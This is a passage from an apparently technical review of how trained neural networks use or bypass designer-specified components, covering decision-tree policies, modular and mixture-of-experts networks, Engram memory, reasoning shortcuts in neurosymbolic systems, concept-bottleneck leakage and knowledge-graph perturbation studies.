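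Finite automata also tolerate small weight changes much better than the exact counters that El-Naggar and colleagues studied. Suppose a state unit keeps itself active through a self-connection with a weight of 8 and has a threshold of 4. Its activation settles at about 0.98, and still does if training lowers the weight by 1 percent, because the activation function pulls it back at every step. In a counter, the same error would compound with every step.

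### Decision trees that become game players

Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. A person writes a decision tree, and their method turns it into a trainable network called a ProLoNet. Each node computes

D = σ(α(w·x − c)),

where x describes the situation, w selects what to check, c is the cutoff and α controls how sharp the decision is. The function σ is the same S-shaped function that KBANN uses.

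In one example, a cart has to balance a pole, and the rule is to move left if the cart is right of center. If the cart is 2 units to the right, a node with w = 1, c = 0 and α = 1 gives D = 0.88, so the network scores "left" at 0.88 and "right" at 0.12. Silva and Gombolay treat these scores as probabilities in the example, but their full method passes them through a softmax, which would make them about 0.68 and 0.32. In both cases, the network often tries actions that go against the rule. The network can also grow during training, by replacing a leaf of the tree with a new decision when this makes the choice of action clearer.

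They trained the trees with PPO, the method that destroyed the written policies in Lehmann's experiment. Here it improved them. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a tree with 10 decision nodes had these win rates against the built-in opponents:

| Opponent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 14.1% | 100% |
| Easy | 10.9% | 100% |
| Medium | 11.3% | 82.2% |
| Hard | 10.7% | 26% |

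None of the other networks won a game against even the easiest opponent in 5,000 attempts, including one first trained to imitate the same rules. Rules written by non-experts also helped. Fifteen volunteers wrote rules for drones that track wildfires, and trees initialized with those rules did better than randomly initialized ones both before and after training.

Training didn't fully repair bad rules here either. In a smaller StarCraft task, the original tree averaged a reward of 8.9 and a random one averaged −1.3. When Silva and Gombolay reversed about 5 percent of the original tree's parameters before training, it averaged 5.1.

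It is unclear how much of the original trees survived. Silva and Gombolay measured how far the parameters had moved and concluded that the trained policies were not just copies of the originals, but they didn't test whether each node still made its intended decision. The rules may have helped mainly by producing useful experience early on, since a player that wins 14 percent of its games has wins to learn from, unlike one that never wins. If so, later training could overwrite the rules without losing the benefit.

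### Why these policies improved and exact ones collapsed

ProLoNets improved under PPO while Lehmann's written players collapsed, possibly because the ProLoNets had softer weights, incomplete rules and, often, more frequent rewards. Silva and Gombolay didn't vary these differences separately, so the comparison has to rely on evidence from both studies.

Soft weights are the most convincing explanation. A ProLoNet node that gives 0.88 still gives about 0.88 if a weight rises by 1 percent, while changes a hundred thousand times smaller seriously damaged Lehmann's players. Soft units also pass on a useful gradient. At an activation of 0.88, the slope of σ is 0.105, or 42 percent of its maximum. If KBANN had used ω = 100 instead of 4, the slope for a satisfied rule would be about 2 × 10⁻²², so training could hardly correct the rule.

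However, tolerance to noise didn't protect Lehmann's more robust players, because PPO also made larger changes to their weights. Size and depth probably matter too. The StarCraft tree had only about 2,400 parameters, far fewer than Lehmann's networks, and it didn't apply the same weights many times in a row. Silva and Gombolay noticed that trees with too many parameters often got worse quickly, presumably because many small changes added up. A direct test would train the same tree from different values of α, but Silva and Gombolay always started α at 1.

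Incomplete rules are a weaker explanation, because Lehmann's players had room to improve and PPO still made them worse. Incomplete rules do make improvement easier, since a perfect policy can only stay the same or get worse. The cart-pole tree had room to improve too, since before training it never balanced the pole for more than about 80 of a possible 500 steps.

Frequent rewards probably help, because they make the gradient less noisy. The wildfire drones got a reward based on their distance from the fire, and the smaller StarCraft task gave a point for every enemy destroyed. KBANN's feedback was even better, because it had a correct answer for every example. Lehmann's standard reward was much less informative, but adding a reward for progress didn't solve the problem for those players, so infrequent rewards can't be the whole explanation.

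As another safeguard in the full StarCraft game, Silva and Gombolay checked after each update whether the player's chance of winning had fallen, and undid the update if it had. This could protect a policy even from harmful updates. They used the check only in the full game, so it can't explain their other results. The cart-pole and lunar-lander trees improved without it, at a step size of 0.01.

### Parts held fixed while the rest learns

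Researchers can also hold a part fixed and train the rest of the network. To judge whether the part is useful, they then have to look at how the rest of the network learns and performs, because the part stays unchanged whether or not it helps.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) does this with an *induction head*, an attention head that finds an earlier match for the current item and copies what came after it. The network was given labeled items and had to label a new one. The circuit needs a first-layer head that attends to the previous token, so that each label carries information about its item. A second-layer head then finds the matching item and copies its label.

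The experimenters replaced some of these steps with perfect versions during training, an intervention they call *clamping*. To clamp the first step, they made a first-layer head always attend to the previous token. For the matching step, they made a second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label. For copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two possible labels directly as the network's output.

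Most versions of the previous-token clamp had little effect on how soon the network learned the task; only clamping every head in the first layer made a larger difference. The other layers still had to learn where to find the supplied information and how to use it, so providing a correct part didn't necessarily shorten training much. The finished circuit could still depend on the clamped head, even if the head didn't speed up learning. Removing it after training would test this.

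Fixed attention can also work in a practical system. *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (2020) replaced learned attention patterns in the encoder, the part of the network that reads the source sentence, with simple fixed ones based on the positions of nearby words. Translation quality didn't fall, and it improved when there was little training data. However, the fixed patterns may have made it harder to distinguish meanings of the same word, which can depend on words further away.

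These patterns determine which positions a head attends to, but not what information it passes on, so good translations alone don't show that the network uses every fixed head.

Many audio networks begin with a *filterbank*, a set of filters that measure the strength of the sound in different frequency ranges. Designers often start the filters on the mel scale, which spaces them to match human perception of pitch. The filters tend to stay close to these positions even when training is free to move them. This could mean that the mel scale is already a good choice, or that the gradients are too weak or the training steps too small to move the filters.

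The units in which a network stores a parameter can affect how far training moves it. Adam typically changes a parameter by no more than about the step size at each update. If a network stores a filter's center frequency in hertz and uses a step size of 10⁻⁴, the filter can move only about 10 hertz in 100,000 steps. If it stores the frequency as a fraction of a 16,000-hertz sampling rate, each step can move the filter by 1.6 hertz, and it could cross the whole range of 8,000 hertz in 5,000 steps. The filter might therefore move much farther in the second network, even though it is equally useful in both.

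A better test is to start the filters in several different places. If they all move toward the mel scale, training favors it. If they stay where they started and the networks perform equally well, the exact positions don't matter much, perhaps because later layers compensate. If they stay where they started but some networks perform clearly worse, training has failed to correct bad starting positions, so a filterbank that stays on the mel scale isn't evidence that the scale is best.

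## Ablation of modular networks: do modules do the jobs they were assigned?

In a modular network, the designer chooses how many modules there are, how they connect and often what each one is for, and gradient descent sets their weights. These modules aren't implanted components in the full sense, because nobody has specified or checked the function each one computes. But they can fail in a similar way, because a module may learn to do something other than its intended job.

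### One question through a module network

*Neural module networks* answer questions about images or texts by assembling a small network for each question. A parser translates the question into a program, and each operation in the program is a trainable module. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, use the sentence "All the dogs are black", which becomes

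equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

Suppose the picture shows a black dog, a brown dog and a ball. An object detector draws a box around each. The *find* module receives the word "dogs" and should give both dogs a probability near 1 and the ball a probability near 0. The *filter* module receives these probabilities and the word "black", and should lower the brown dog's probability. The counts are then 2 dogs and 1 black dog, so *equal* returns "false".

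Training usually rewards only the final answer. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, a network correctly answered "false" even though its *find* module had missed one of the dogs. The network had merged finding and filtering into a single step.

### Correct answers from modules that do other jobs

To measure how common this is, Subramanian and colleagues marked the correct boxes for every step in 536 examples. The task was to judge whether a sentence describes a pair of images. They scored the modules by F1, which is high only if a module selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The best possible score was 0.89, because the detector doesn't propose a suitable box for every object. They also gave the model the correct programs, so parsing errors can't explain low scores.

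| Version of the network | Answers correct | Module score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible *count* module that also receives image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* only adds up the probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small *count* module without image features | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with *find* and *filter* pretrained on known boxes | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with pretraining and isolated words | 68.7% | 0.47 |

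The network with the most accurate answers had the least faithful modules. Its *count* module received image features, so it could do the work of *find* and *filter* itself. A module that only adds up probabilities can't do this. If the correct count is 2 and the probabilities add up to 1.2, training can reduce the error only by changing the probabilities. But addition can also produce a wrong count, since 20 boxes that each have a 5 percent probability of being a dog add up to one dog.

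Word representations were another side channel. Language models represent each word in context, so the representation of "car" in "red car" can already contain the color. *Find* may then select only red cars, making *filter* redundant. Computing each word's representation without the rest of the sentence raised the module score but lowered accuracy.

The best version reached only about half the possible score, and it did much worse on rare objects. *Find* scored 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins.

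A second network, which answered questions about texts, could bypass its other modules by using one called *extract-answer*, which predicted the answer directly from the passage. Whenever the parser chose this module, the others got no training. Removing *extract-answer* reduced the modules' average error (measured as cross-entropy) from 9.5 to 6.9, but it also lowered the score for correct answers from 63.5 to 60.8.

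Supervising some of the intermediate steps worked better, reducing the modules' error from 11.2 to 6.5 without making the answers less accurate. When Subramanian and colleagues trained the network on questions about maximums and tested it on questions about minimums, this supervision raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3. But in the image experiments, more faithful networks didn't generalize better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. So faithful modules may make a network easier to check without making it more reliable.

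### Wiring that makes a division of labor possible

How modules are connected can matter more than what they are named. In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) trained networks to answer questions such as "Is there an A left of a B?" about images of five scattered letters and digits. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first character with only one second character, and the test questions used all the other pairs.

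Each network had three modules. In the *tree* layout, two modules receive the image, one with the first character and the other with the second, and the third module combines their outputs according to the relation. In the *chain* layout, each module's output feeds the next.

The tree answered questions about new pairs almost perfectly. The chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the task easily when training included every pair. This is probably because the second module in a chain receives information about the first character and can learn to recognize particular pairs, while the second module in the tree never receives that information. The test scores whole networks, so it is only indirect evidence that each module does its own job.

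Bahdanau and colleagues then let networks learn which layout to use. Each network computed an answer with both layouts and weighted the two answers by a learned probability. The table shows the results on the hardest version for two module designs. In the first, all of a module's weights depend on the word it receives, while in the second, most weights are the same for every word.

| Module design | Weight on the tree at the start | After training | Errors on new pairs |
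|---|---|---|---|
| Word-specific weights | 10% | 8% | 31.9% |
| Word-specific weights | 50% | 56% | 1.6% |
| Word-specific weights | 90% | 96% | 0.2% |
| Mostly shared weights | 10% | 0% | 47.5% |
| Mostly shared weights | 50% | 94% | 0.8% |
| Mostly shared weights | 90% | 100% | 0.4% |

Networks that initially favored the chain layout kept favoring it, since it also fits the training questions. A designer therefore can't rely on training to select the layout that generalizes.

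Modules also need to have very few connections between them to specialize. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) measured how separate two sub-networks were on a scale where two equal, unconnected halves would score 0.5. On two of its three measures, specialization began to rise only above 0.49, and a network at 0.35 showed little or none. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024) cites similar evidence that modules become coupled unless training includes strong regularizers, which are extra terms that penalize unwanted solutions.

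### Whether training finds the division by itself

In many modular networks, the designer doesn't assign jobs to the modules, but provides several identical ones and hopes they will specialize. A *router* sets how much each module contributes to the output for each input. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie, 2022) tested whether such modules specialize, using artificial tasks for which the ideal division of labor was known.

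In the simplest task, the input is two numbers and a label identifying the rule to apply. Each rule combines the numbers differently, for example by adding or subtracting them. The modular networks had as many modules as rules, so each module could learn one rule. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, with an unlimited supply of new examples.

They measured two problems separately. *Collapse* means that some modules are hardly used. One of their measures is

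collapse = 1 − R × (share of the least-used module),

where R is the number of modules. If four modules handle 40, 30, 25 and 5 percent of the work, collapse is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. *Specialization* measures how close the network comes to using a different module for each rule. A router that chooses at random has no collapse, but it also has no specialization, because every module does a bit of everything.

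Networks whose router was fixed to the correct assignment usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment specialized more than random ones but far from perfectly, and they specialized less well as the number of rules grew. Giving the router only the rule label as input helped slightly. Modular networks beat ordinary ones of the same kind, but often by a small margin. Mittal and colleagues didn't tune the training settings, so better settings might narrow the gap between learned and correct assignments.

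### How a small preference becomes a collapse

Collapse can come from a feedback loop between the router and the modules. In an invented example, modules A and B both start with an error of 1, and the router at first sends 55 percent of the examples to A. Each round multiplies a module's error by 1 − s/2, where s is the module's share of the examples. The router then multiplies the odds of choosing A by B's error divided by A's error.

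After the first round, A's error is 0.725 and B's is 0.775. The odds of choosing A rise from 1.22 to 1.31, so A gets 57 percent of the next examples and again improves faster.

| Rounds completed | A's error | B's error | Next examples sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 78% |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 97% |

B can still learn, but it no longer gets enough examples. Even if B starts slightly better, with an error of 0.9 instead of 1, A still receives 97 percent of the examples after eight rounds. An implanted module could lose out in the same way to a worse module that the router happens to favor early.

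The loop can become permanent in a *mixture of experts*, a design used in many large language models. Usually, each layer has many parallel MLPs, called experts, and the router sends each token only to the few with the highest scores. As Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) explain in *Branch-Train-MiX*, an expert that is never selected gets no training signal, so it is unlikely to recover.

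The usual remedy is a *load-balancing* loss, which penalizes uneven use:

L = αN Σ uᵢpᵢ, summed over the N experts,

where uᵢ is the share of the work that expert i receives, pᵢ is the router's average probability for it, and α sets the strength. With two experts and u equal to p, the sum times N is 1 for an even split, 1.64 for a 90–10 split and 2 if one expert does everything. The loss keeps every expert in use, but it doesn't determine which expert does which job.

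### Experts that start with a role

Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried to assign the modules' roles in advance. They trained one copy of the language model Llama-2 7B on mathematics, another on computer code and a third on Wikipedia. They then turned the MLPs of these copies and of the original model into four experts in a single network, averaged the remaining weights, and trained the whole network together with a new router.

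Without load balancing, the router relied heavily on the math expert and hardly used the code expert. Accuracy on HumanEval, a programming test, was 19.5 percent, compared with 27.4 percent with load balancing. But accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, was higher without load balancing, at 34.6 percent compared with 29.8 percent. The average over five tests was almost the same (34.6 and 34.7), so one could not tell from it that the router hardly used one of the experts.

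Freezing the experts didn't help, because the router could still bypass the code expert. In a run without load balancing, the model with frozen experts scored 18.3 percent on HumanEval.

Load balancing brought the code expert back into use, but the experts kept their assigned roles only in part. The code expert became the dominant expert for mathematics as well as code. The network sent many school mathematics problems to the code expert and the original Llama-2 expert, and relied more on the math expert for harder problems.

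In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues got a cleaner division. They copied every layer of a small language model four times, to make experts for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Training had three stages:

1. The experts trained on 3,055 examples in which another language model had assigned each sentence to an expert.
2. The experts were frozen while the router learned to choose among them, using the same examples.
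3. The whole network trained on 939,000 general examples, with no further instructions about which expert to use.

The roles lasted through the third stage. In a model with 1 billion parameters before copying, test questions were routed almost the same way as before. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. Removing the language expert lowered almost every score, which makes sense because the early layers sent most tokens to it.

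The second stage may explain why these roles lasted better than those in *Branch-Train-MiX*. When joint training began, the router already sent logic problems to the logic expert, so the feedback loop that causes collapse would have strengthened the assigned role. But the two studies also differ in their experts, data and step sizes, which could explain the result instead.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues copied only the MLPs and let the experts share attention heads, a 1-billion-parameter model still specialized, but 1.7- and 3-billion-parameter models did not. The 3-billion-parameter model did specialize with full copies. With shared attention, a larger network may have enough capacity to solve the tasks without giving its experts separate roles.

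### Engram: fixed addresses, learned contents

A designer can also fix how a module finds information and let training decide what it stores. *Engram*, a lookup memory inside a language model, works this way. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University built it to store common phrases and names so that the network doesn't have to recompute them each time (*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, 2026).

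At each position, Engram takes the last two and the last three tokens. A fixed formula, called a hash, converts each of these sequences into row numbers in large tables, and the rows contain learned numbers. "Princess of Wales" therefore always leads to the same rows, whatever the rest of the sentence. Different phrases can share a row, so Engram uses eight separate hashes for each length. A learned gate then compares the retrieved information with the context:

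α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d),

where h is the content of the residual stream, k is computed from the retrieved rows, d is the length of these lists and σ again gives a value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the retrieved information by α and, after a small further transformation, adds it to the residual stream.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model with 26.7 billion parameters, of which 5.7 billion were in Engram, and compared it with a mixture-of-experts model of the same size. The Engram model had 55 routed experts per layer instead of 72. It did better on knowledge tests such as MMLU (60.4 against 57.4 percent), and its lead was larger on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks (55.9 against 50.9 percent).

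The reasoning gains suggest that Engram frees the early layers for other work. An ordinary language model may need about six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a particular person rather than a country or a title. In the Engram model, the representations of names at layer 5 were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the comparison model. The early layers' content was also closer to the final prediction. In a smaller network with a single Engram module, the module helped most at the second layer and less at deeper ones, where earlier layers had probably already done more of its work.

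Ablation supports the intended division of labor, although similar representations don't prove that the early layers stopped assembling phrases. When Engram's output was switched off, the model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its performance on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text.

Two design choices probably helped the network adopt Engram. Engram was present from the start of training, before other parts had learned to do its job. Cheng and colleagues also trained its rows with a larger step size and no weight decay. Weight decay could have shrunk the row for a rare phrase between appearances.

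### What ablation misses when other parts compensate

Engram also shows that a trained network can depend on a module it could have done nearly as well without. The Engram model scored 50.7 percent on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, but only about 15 percent, or 29 percent of its original score, when the memory was switched off. A comparison model trained without the memory, with those parameters used for more experts, scored 48.8 percent. Other parts of a network can evidently learn most of the same facts if the memory is absent throughout training. Cheng and colleagues warn that switching off the memory puts the network in a state it never trained in, which may add to the damage.

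Compensation can also happen immediately and make an important module look dispensable, as may be the case with the GPT-2 heads that have backups. Mixture-of-experts models compensate by design. In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested Command A+, an open 218-billion-parameter model that uses 8 of 128 routed experts for each token. When they blocked an expert, the router selected the next-best one and rescaled the contributions. Blocking up to 32 of the most widely used experts reduced accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by only about 11 percentage points, with no sudden drop.

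They also blocked six groups of 16 experts that the router seemed to select most often for particular subjects or languages. A group counted as a module if blocking it hurt its own area more than blocking 16 random experts did, and hurt other areas at most a third as much as its own. Only the Arabic group clearly met both criteria. Blocking that group raised the model's *perplexity* on Arabic text (roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between) from 8.2 to 49.

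Results for the other groups depended on the measure. Blocking the code group didn't change the model's score on 60 programming problems, but it made the model much worse at predicting the text of such problems. Other experts may have compensated when the model wrote programs, or the test may have been too small to detect a loss. The Spanish group passed with one set of texts and failed with another. Salomone and colleagues conclude that a claim of modularity should hold across several measures and an independent set of texts.

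## Audits of neurosymbolic hybrids: fixed rules, shortcuts and side channels

The modules in the previous section could change function because training set their weights. A designer can prevent this by writing the component as a logical rule, a table of facts or a physical equation, and training a network around it. Researchers call systems that combine networks with symbolic rules *neurosymbolic*. Training can't overwrite a fixed rule, but the network can still give it inputs with the wrong meaning, or produce answers without using the rule.

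### Exact rules, wrong symbols

In many neurosymbolic systems, a neural network called the *concept extractor* translates the input into symbols, such as digits or "red light", and fixed rules then derive the answer from these symbols. Training usually supervises only the answer, because labeling every symbol is expensive.

Suppose the task is to add the digits in two images, and every training example shows a handwritten 0 and a handwritten 1, with the sum 1. The network could learn to read both digits correctly, or it could read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, and the sum would be right either way. More examples of this pair wouldn't expose the swap, but an example with two 0s would, because the network would answer 2 instead of 0.

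In this case, the starting weights decide which solution the network learns. Let p be the probability that it reads the 0 as a "1", and q the probability that it reads the 1 as a "1", with "0" as the only alternative. The probability of the correct sum is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

If gradient descent acts directly on p and q, it changes p at rate 1 − 2q and q at rate 1 − 2p. The difference q − p therefore grows at a rate of twice its current size until p or q reaches 0 or 1. A network learns the right digits if q starts slightly above p, and swaps them if q starts slightly below.

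*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a *reasoning shortcut* as a solution that fits the training data as well as possible but uses symbols that don't match the intended ones. It also shows how to count shortcuts by listing every way to relabel the true symbols and keeping those for which the rules still give the right answer on all combinations in the training data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a training set with only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit, and 59 of them are wrong.

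*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. If two symbols can be swapped without violating any constraint, the answers can't determine which is which.

### How common shortcuts are

Marconato and colleagues tested three kinds of neurosymbolic systems. DeepProbLog computes the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the symbols. Semantic Loss penalizes a network for symbols inconsistent with the answer. Logic Tensor Networks replace true and false with degrees of truth.

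The first experiments used training sets that contained every possible combination of symbols. When the task was to determine whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s, all the near-optimal models had learned a shortcut. When the task was to add two digits, the share of near-optimal models that had learned a shortcut was 96.7 percent for DeepProbLog, 82.9 percent for Semantic Loss and 100 percent for Logic Tensor Networks.

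Shortcuts arose even with complete data because the extractor could process all the symbols together. With three bits, such an extractor can replace each of the eight combinations with any of the four that have the same parity, which allows 4⁸ = 65,536 solutions. If one shared network reads each bit separately, it can only keep the bits, flip them or always return the same value. Flipping all three bits reverses the parity, and returning a constant value always gives the same parity, so only the correct reading works. For addition, a shared reader has to get a digit d right if training pairs it with itself, because twice its reading must equal 2d. When Marconato and colleagues made the extractors process each symbol separately, none of the models learned shortcuts on either task.

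This wasn't enough when the data were incomplete. In the next experiment, training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd digits. A network can swap even and odd digits here, because a sum like 12 can be 4 + 8 or 5 + 7. The table gives F1 scores in percent, first for the sums and then for the digits.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
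|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Some digit labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Digit labels and entropy term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |
| Digit labels, entropy and reconstruction terms | 95.4 / 96.2 | 99.5 / 47.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 |

The entropy term rewards a network for using all the digits equally often, and the reconstruction term requires it to recreate the image from its symbols. Random guessing would score about 10 percent on the digits, so a score near zero means the networks consistently misread them. No single remedy worked reliably. Semantic Loss remained the hardest to fix, probably because it predicts the sum with a separate neural layer that doesn't have to use the digits.

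Training on a second task can also help. On a dataset with only three pairs of digits, networks that learned just the sum had digit scores of about zero, and networks that learned just the product scored between 38 and 78 percent. Networks that learned both scored at least 98 percent. The sum and product together determine the two digits but not which image shows which, so at least one digit has to appear in more than one pair to settle the order. Adding the product would not help with the 0 and 1 in the first example.

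Shortcuts also appeared in real driving scenes, where DeepProbLog had to choose actions using 21 concepts such as pedestrians and traffic lights. It scored 71.4 percent on the actions but only 39.4 percent on the concepts. Supervising the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 percent and lowered the action score to 68.2 percent. A developer who selected models by action score alone would therefore choose the one with worse concepts.

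Swapping values inside the network wouldn't reveal these errors. If an experimenter replaces the symbol "0" with "5", the sum rises by 5, as designed. The network uses the rule but has repurposed it by changing what the rule's inputs mean.

This is harmless if only the answers matter and the rules never change. In an example from Marconato and colleagues' overview, a car that stops for pedestrians and red lights can confuse the two and still stop every time. If an ambulance reuses the same extractor with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, it may drive on when there are pedestrians on the road. Formal verification has the same weakness, since a proof that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is true doesn't guarantee that the symbol is true when there is a pedestrian.

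Recent remedies try to reduce the number of labels needed. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares inputs with prototypes of each concept, and reports significantly better concepts with very little supervision on tasks that include the even-odd digits and driving scenes. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in one matrix and find that how the rules connect to the network strongly affects shortcuts. But better training can't resolve a real symmetry without additional information from labels, another task or assumptions built into the network.

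### Concept layers that carry more than concepts

If labels for the concepts are available, a designer can train the symbols directly. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a *concept bottleneck model* as an encoder that predicts human-labeled concepts from the input, followed by a classifier that predicts the answer from those concepts alone. This should prevent most shortcuts, but the concept values can still carry hidden information.

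Suppose a model identifies birds, and two species both have red beaks. The encoder might return 0.91 for "red beak" on one species and 0.97 on the other. Both values correctly mean "yes", but the classifier can use the difference to tell the species apart. This is called *leakage*. Replacing both values with 1 removes this information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage. One replaces the predicted concepts with the true ones, which shouldn't lower accuracy if the classifier uses what the concepts mean. The other retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image, so accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10 percent with ten classes. The paper's own model showed no leakage in either test. Because the shuffling test retrains the network, it shows whether this kind of model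 can learn to leak, but not how much the original model relies on leakage.

Concept lists are rarely complete, and a strict bottleneck often lowers accuracy, so many designs add a deliberate side channel. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that when a person corrects a concept, the side channel usually keeps its old value and may still support the original mistake. It therefore models the concepts and the side channel together, so that a correction also changes related values in the side channel. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) instead switches off the whole side channel at random during training, which encourages the model to use the concepts where it can.

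Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel by comparing its normal prediction with one in which the side channel carries no information about the current input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of inputs on which the two predictions agree. Models trained only for accuracy generally relied heavily on their side channels, and penalizing the difference between the two predictions reduced this reliance considerably.

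A model can score high without using its concepts when one answer is much more common than the others. Suppose the correct answer is "safe" for 95 percent of inputs, and a perfectly accurate model takes its answers entirely from the side channel. Without the channel, it would always answer "safe". Its predictions with and without the channel would then agree on 95 percent of inputs, for a score of 0.95. Scoring each answer separately would reveal the problem, because the predictions would never agree on the unsafe inputs.

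The score can be low even when the concepts are adequate. Debot and Marra give the example of an answer that is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true. The concepts fully determine the answer, but a linear classifier can't compute it from them, so the model still needs its side channel.

### A language model with a concept layer

The company Guide Labs has built a concept layer into a language model with 8 billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe this model, Steerling-8B. Its library contains 33,732 named concepts, and the model also learns about three times as many unnamed ones. Just before the output layer, it splits the hidden state h into three parts:

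h = k + u + ε,

where k comes from the named concepts, u from the unnamed ones, and the residual ε is whatever remains. The output layer is linear, so each part makes an exact contribution to the score of every possible token.

The name "bottleneck" is misleading here because no information has to pass through the concepts. The residual contains everything they leave out, so the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual always add up to the original hidden state. Training encourages the model to use the concepts in two ways. One loss term trains the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss, and the residual is dropped at random, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later.

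Madsen and colleagues report a concept contribution of 87.6 percent for the finished base model. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the release announcement, gives a figure of over 84 percent. The measure is

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|),

where K, U and E are the contributions of the three parts to a token's score. It counts named and unnamed concepts together. If K is 1, U is 6 and E is 1, the result is 87.5 percent, but the named concepts supply only an eighth of the total. Contributions can also cancel. If K is 4, U is −4 and E is 1, the result is 89 percent, although the residual accounts for the whole net score. The reported figure therefore doesn't show how much the predictions depend on concepts that a person could recognize.

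Leaving out the residual would raise the measure to 100 percent by construction. Madsen and colleagues tried this in smaller models but kept the residual because the models lost too much capability without it. Evidently, some useful information didn't fit into the concepts, named or unnamed.

The researchers also tested steering by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state. Another language model rated how strongly the concept appeared in the text on a scale from 0 to 2. Near the end of pretraining, the average rating was 0.03 without steering, 0.91 when the prompt described the concept and 1.07 with steering. But about a third of the concepts never became active in the concept layer, no matter how strong the steering was. Further training, some of it on responding to steering, raised the average with steering to 1.25.

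This shows that the concept directions can influence the text, but it doesn't show that the model uses the same concepts in ordinary predictions, because the added direction also reaches the output through the residual. An experimenter could test that by removing a named concept's contribution during normal use, without letting the residual absorb it, and checking whether the predictions change as the concept's name implies.

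### Knowledge graphs with the wrong facts

Another kind of fixed component, the *knowledge graph*, stores facts as labeled links between entities, such as "child – at location – classroom". In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks trained with such graphs depend on the facts in them. They trained and froze each network, altered every link in its graph, and measured its performance again.

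The table shows the accuracy of one network, MHGRN, on two question-answering tests and the area under the curve (AUC) for two movie recommenders. An AUC of 50 is chance. The networks in the first row had no graph during training.

| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Movies, KGCN | Movies, RippleNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
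| Link labels swapped | 53.4 | 67.3 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| All but 10 links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 | 90.4 | 90.2 |
| Labels replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 | 96.5 | 97.3 |

Raman and colleagues conclude that these networks don't use the graphs as people would. The evidence is strongest on OpenBookQA, where deleting nearly the whole graph lowered the score by only 0.4 points. When the experimenters replaced the graph's representation with zeros, the network still scored 66.4 percent, 4.4 points better than a network trained without a graph. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than the facts available at test time, perhaps a change in how the rest of the network learned.

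On CommonsenseQA, swapping the labels removed the entire benefit of the graph, so the network was using the graph's content. About half of the benefit survived when a program chose the new labels, but Raman and colleagues had trained this program to preserve performance while making the graph less like the original. This result shows that a graph can look wrong to people and still contain signals useful to the network, but not that its content doesn't matter.

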